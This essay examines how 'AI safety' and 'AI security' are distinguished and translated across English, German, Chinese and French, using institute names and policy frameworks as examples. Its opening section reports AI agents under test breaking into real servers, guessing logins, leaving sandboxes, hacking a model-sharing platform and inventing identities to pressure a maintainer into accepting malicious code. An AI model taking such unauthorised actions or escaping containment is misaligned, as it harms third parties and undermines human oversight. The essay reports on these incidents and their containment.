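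When a model breaks into a server, its developer has a safety problem and the server's owner has a security problem. It is probably best to describe the event from both sides, as with the escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright. Either way, the owner should repair the flaw the model used, since a criminal could use it too.

Anthropic published the October report under the heading "Alignment" and wrote of "unintended model actions", comparing their severity with that of earlier incidents "from an alignment and security perspective". Journalists chose different verbs for the same events. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) uses the language of burglary, while *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) is closer to the company's language. Southern reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live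 web access for its internal evaluations, which is containment, the standard method of biosafety.

The earlier incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July, were more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", which makes the incidents sound like ordinary accidents.

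The faulty connection let the models reach real companies, but it does not fully explain what they did there. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and ran it again. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The company called the behaviour "misaligned" but narrow, because the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

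Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes two ways a model can get out of a sealed test environment. In a "sandbox escape", the model exploits a flaw in the environment. In a "misconfiguration", people have set up the environment incorrectly. The first is like a hole in a laboratory wall and the second like a door left open, although a model, unlike a virus, can look for holes. In evaluations run with its own sandbox tools, Anthropic found no escapes to outside systems but several misconfigurations that models had used. It has since added software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

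Other companies' models have been involved in similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model entered the systems of three real companies during a test, partly by guessing login details that it treated as within the test's scope. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The OpenAI incident and Anthropic's summer incidents led the EU's AI Office to question both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Although security is the first topic listed, Virkkunen's statement is about loss of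 control, which the code treats as a safety risk.

The legal argument has been about whether the AI Act applies at all. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its reach, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that it may cover models a company has never released. As of 6 December, officials were still assessing the companies' answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

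## AI safety and AI security in translation

When an AI model breaks into a server, English speakers can argue over whether to call it a safety problem or a security problem, but translators often don't have two words to choose between. A good test is to translate a sentence about the renaming of Britain's institute in February 2025: "The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute."

| Language | Translation | What a reader would conclude |
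|---|---|---|
| German | *Das KI-Sicherheitsinstitut ist jetzt das KI-Sicherheitsinstitut.* | The name is the same |
| Chinese | 人工智能安全研究所现在是人工智能安全研究所。 | The name is the same |
| French, with *sécurité* for both words | *L'Institut de sécurité de l'IA est désormais l'Institut de sécurité de l'IA.* | The name is the same |
| French, following nuclear usage | *L'Institut de sûreté de l'IA est désormais l'Institut de sécurité de l'IA.* | The name changed from *sûreté* to *sécurité* |
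| French, following laboratory usage | *L'Institut de sécurité de l'IA est désormais l'Institut de sûreté de l'IA.* | The name changed from *sécurité* to *sûreté* |

(*KI*, *IA* and 人工智能 all mean AI.) The change from "safety" to "security" disappears in German and Chinese because *Sicherheit* and 安全 (*anquan*) can each mean either. French can show the change, but the two versions that do so use the same pair of words with opposite meanings.

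In the week of the renaming, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, noticed the problem of translating the two terms into Chinese. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) calls English "one of the few languages" that separate safety from security. This understates how many languages can make the distinction, since Danish, Estonian and French each have two words.

*Sicherheit* and *anquan* also don't simply combine the meanings of "safety" and "security". The linguistic study *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) paraphrases all these words in very simple vocabulary that translates easily. It finds that their meanings differ more than many people would expect, in ways related to culture.

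### A German institute with three English names

Fox and Leicht, who work for Kira, a German think tank on AI risks, wrote *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (2025) for a specialist news service. The German text leaves both names in English when it reports that Britain's "AI Safety Institute" is now the "Security Institute". It later calls for a German *KI-Sicherheits-Institut*, which could be a translation of either name.

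In June 2026 the German government decided to create such an institute, and this time the difficulty was in translating from German into English. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) could use *Sicherheitsinstitut* without choosing between "safety" and "security". People writing in English had to choose, and they disagreed about which the government meant.

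The news agency dpa used "safety" for the German institute in *Germany to set up AI safety institute*. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* has "Safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) also uses both words for the institute. German officials used a third name, the "German AI Safety and Security Institute", in their joint statement with Britain, which UK AISI dates to 30 June 2026. The statement, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces, uses this name beside "UK AI Security Institute".

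Germany's aerospace centre uses both words in English, calling its *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*. This is probably the most accurate translation when a German body does both kinds of work, but it doesn't suit every use of *KI-Sicherheit*. In 2025, for example, members of parliament asked about *KI-Sicherheitsforschung* in a question whose title was about the risks of AI systems behaving autonomously (the title appears in the government's reply, Bundesregierung 2025). An English speaker would call that "AI safety research".

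The new institute covers both safety and security. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that it began as a joint operation of two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers "security", and the Federal Network Agency, which is also due to supervise the market under the EU's AI Act, covers "safety". Newswav's report on the decision, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, defines "AI security" as protection against cyberattacks and "AI safety" as making sure that models do not become dangerous for humanity. So German officials distinguish the two ideas when they assign work, and they borrow the English words to do it.

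The institute's remit was still unsettled in the summer of 2026, and the English name people chose often reflected how broad they thought it should be. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wanted the institute to concentrate on threats from the most advanced models to national security and technological sovereignty, and its press release uses the name "AI Security Institute" (Bitkom, 2026). Fox and Leicht wanted a similarly narrow remit and used the same name. A group of researchers had proposed a "German AI Safety Institute", as CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* calls it. Wählisch reports that researchers from one of the centres involved wanted the remit to include privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in employment and healthcare.

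The pattern has exceptions. One entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying, Lobbyregister (2026), calls for an "AI Safety Institut" because of cyberattacks. In its entry, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI avoided choosing between "safety" and "security" by using the German word, which covers both. Supporters of either remit could back a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, so the word is useful for building support, though less useful for deciding whom the institute should hire.

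A broad word also helps when an event is hard to classify in English. In July 2026, as Wählisch recounts, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on the person who had to approve it. An English writer has to choose between calling this a safety incident and a security incident, while a German writer can use *Sicherheitsvorfall*, which covers both, and go on to describe what the agent did.

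### What *anquan* covers in China's AI framework

The title of a government-backed Chinese document, 人工智能安全治理框架, has a similar ambiguity. TC260, the standards committee that issued it, calls it the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English. It published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later.

The official English translation of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* translates *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". The heading "Principles for AI safety governance" is followed by a principle about "sustainable security" and "equal emphasis on development and security". The translators had reason to switch, because that principle uses the language of Chinese national security policy, where *anquan* is usually translated as "security". But English readers cannot see that the heading and the principle contain the same Chinese word.

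Sheehan and Singer (2025) examine the second version in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They write that the official English text uses "safety" throughout, although a line they quote from it mentions "security flaws". The second version covers nearly thirty risks. The table sorts some of them, along with first-version risks listed in Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, by the word an English-speaking specialist would probably choose.

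| Risk in the framework | Version | Likely English term |
|---|---|---|
| Models that are biased, unreliable or hard to interpret | 1.0 | Safety |
| Tampering and adversarial attacks, which use misleading inputs to make a model fail | 1.0 | Security |
| Flaws in an open-source model that spread to models built on it | 2.0 | Safety if they cause errors; security if attackers can exploit them |
| Criminals training "malicious models" | 2.0 | Security in Britain; often safety elsewhere |
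| Terrorists obtaining knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | 2.0 | Security in Britain; safety in the EU code |
| Humans losing control of an advanced AI system | 2.0 | Safety |
| Emotional dependence on AI | 2.0 | Safety, in its broader senses |
| Falling demand for traditional labour | 2.0 | Usually neither |
| Politically sensitive or otherwise forbidden content | Both | Neither; "content security" in Chinese policy |

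In English-language AI policy, "loss of control" normally means that people can no longer control an AI system. The second version also uses the phrase in a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, which is about terrorists acquiring them. Counting the phrase would therefore overstate Chinese concern about runaway AI.

### Misreading Chinese policy in both directions

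Specialists on Chinese AI policy mostly warn against reading *anquan* too narrowly as "AI safety". An earlier analysis, Carnegie Endowment (2024), calls the double meaning an "unfortunate linguistic ambiguity" that complicates attempts to follow Chinese debates about catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer explain that "AI safety" suggests extreme risks in international discussion, while *anquan* can also cover protecting models from hackers and keeping politically sensitive material out of their answers. A foreigner who read only the framework's English title could conclude that China had written a policy about catastrophic AI.

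The circumstances of its publication suggest a wider purpose. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released the second version during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Sheehan and Singer note that control over political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues more bluntly that important parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". On this view, an accurate translation would not remove the disagreement, because the regulator would regard a chatbot's refusal to discuss a political protest as safe even though it fails the user.

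The opposite mistake is to assume that *anquan* is only about hackers and censorship. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published a translation titled *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). Its passage on "security issues" goes back to the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov proposed in 1942, though an English reader might expect a paper on computer security. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which is clearly a matter of "AI safety".

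The second version of the framework also contains material that would fit in any English document on AI safety. It proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and puts human control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the version's most important updates. Chinese interest in such risks predates the framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, and traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

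Both mistakes are easiest to make with a short official phrase. In 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to set up oversight systems for the *anquan* of artificial intelligence, and a common English translation renders the word as "safety". The resolution could lead to tests for dangerous abilities, stricter censorship or both. A translator could add the Chinese word in brackets, but readers would still need to look at what regulators did next.

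A Chinese writer reporting the British renaming could keep the English names, as Fox and Leicht did in German, or translate "security" as 安保 (*anbao*), the second half of one Chinese word for biosecurity. *Anbao* would make the change visible, but it suggests guards and protected premises, so it suits protecting model weights better than researching what a model might do.

### French: *sécurité* for almost everything

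France announced its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA) in early 2025, around the time Britain was renaming its own institute. Fox and Leicht list INESIA among the world's AI safety and security institutes, and *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security". A literal translation, "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security", resembles Britain's new name, but nothing in the French shows that INESIA's founders preferred "security" to "safety".

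Canadian usage is better evidence about the word *sécurité*, because the federal government names its bodies in both English and French. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, so *sécurité* is the official French for "safety" in this name. Canadian laboratories likewise use *biosécurité* to mean biosafety.

The resemblance to laboratories ends there. If AI usage fully followed the biological pattern, protection against theft and attack would be *sûreté de l'IA*, as it is *biosûreté* in a laboratory. But computer specialists already call protection against hackers *cybersécurité* and are unlikely to rename it for AI models. If AI usage followed the nuclear pattern, "AI safety" would be *sûreté de l'IA*, and neither institute chose that. The names therefore follow neither pattern. *Sécurité* covers both safety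 and security, much like *Sicherheit*, and *sûreté* remains available to anyone who wants to distinguish them.

A French translation of the title of the EU code's "Safety and Security" chapter has to make that contrast, because *Sécurité et sécurité* would not make sense. A nuclear engineer would read *Sûreté et sécurité* as "safety and security", but a laboratory biologist would read it as "security and safety". The title wouldn't mislead either of them, since the chapter covers both subjects, but either word could be misunderstood when it appears alone in the text. For example, a biologist who read that a company must improve the *sécurité* of its model might think this meant preventing accidents, when the English requires protection against theft. As in laboratory documents, *protection contre le vol* would be clearer.

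### Possible confusions and recorded ones

British and Chinese officials could agree to exchange information on "AI safety", or 人工智能安全 in the Chinese text, and mean different things by it. The British might send tests for misaligned behaviour and the Chinese might send rules on forbidden content, and each side would think the other had missed the point. However, none of these specialists reports a negotiation, summit declaration or joint report in which this happened. Carnegie's analysts describe difficulty in interpreting Chinese documents, not a failed agreement.

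Diplomats can also prevent some of the trouble by using both words. The British and German governments did so in the title of their 2026 statement, which calls the safe and secure development and deployment of advanced AI "a common strategic interest". Outsiders are less careful with the terms, as when France and Germany announced a partnership that July and the news service MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) used "AI security" in its headline and "AI safety" in its summary.

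Translating the title of the *International AI Safety Report* into German or Chinese would probably do little harm, because the 2025 report used "AI safety" broadly enough to include misuse, and *KI-Sicherheit* and 人工智能安全 are at least as broad. Confusion might otherwise seem likely, since the report's expert panel has members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and its secretariat works inside an institute with "Security" in its name. A German announcement, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026*, leaves the names of the report and the secretariat's host institute in English.

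Some smaller errors come from applying a later name to an earlier commitment. At their Seoul summit in 2024, governments supported institutes that would carry out "AI safety research" and testing. Pralle and colleagues quote this wording, but their introduction describes the commitment as one to "AI Safety and Security Institutes". Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) similarly uses "AI Safety/Security". Fox and Leicht write *Institute für KI-Sicherheit*, which is accurate, but only because *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security.

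In June 2026, sixteen months after the renaming, Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* still referred to the "British AI Safety Institute". The same German trade publication used the correct name that month in *Germany's AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026). A translator may have translated *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* back into English and picked the wrong word, though an out-of-date note could also explain the error.

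The clearest disagreement about what the renaming meant is between two descriptions written in English. The Center for AI Policy feared a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, says the new name reflects "a broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. The entry also dates the change to January 2025, a month too early.
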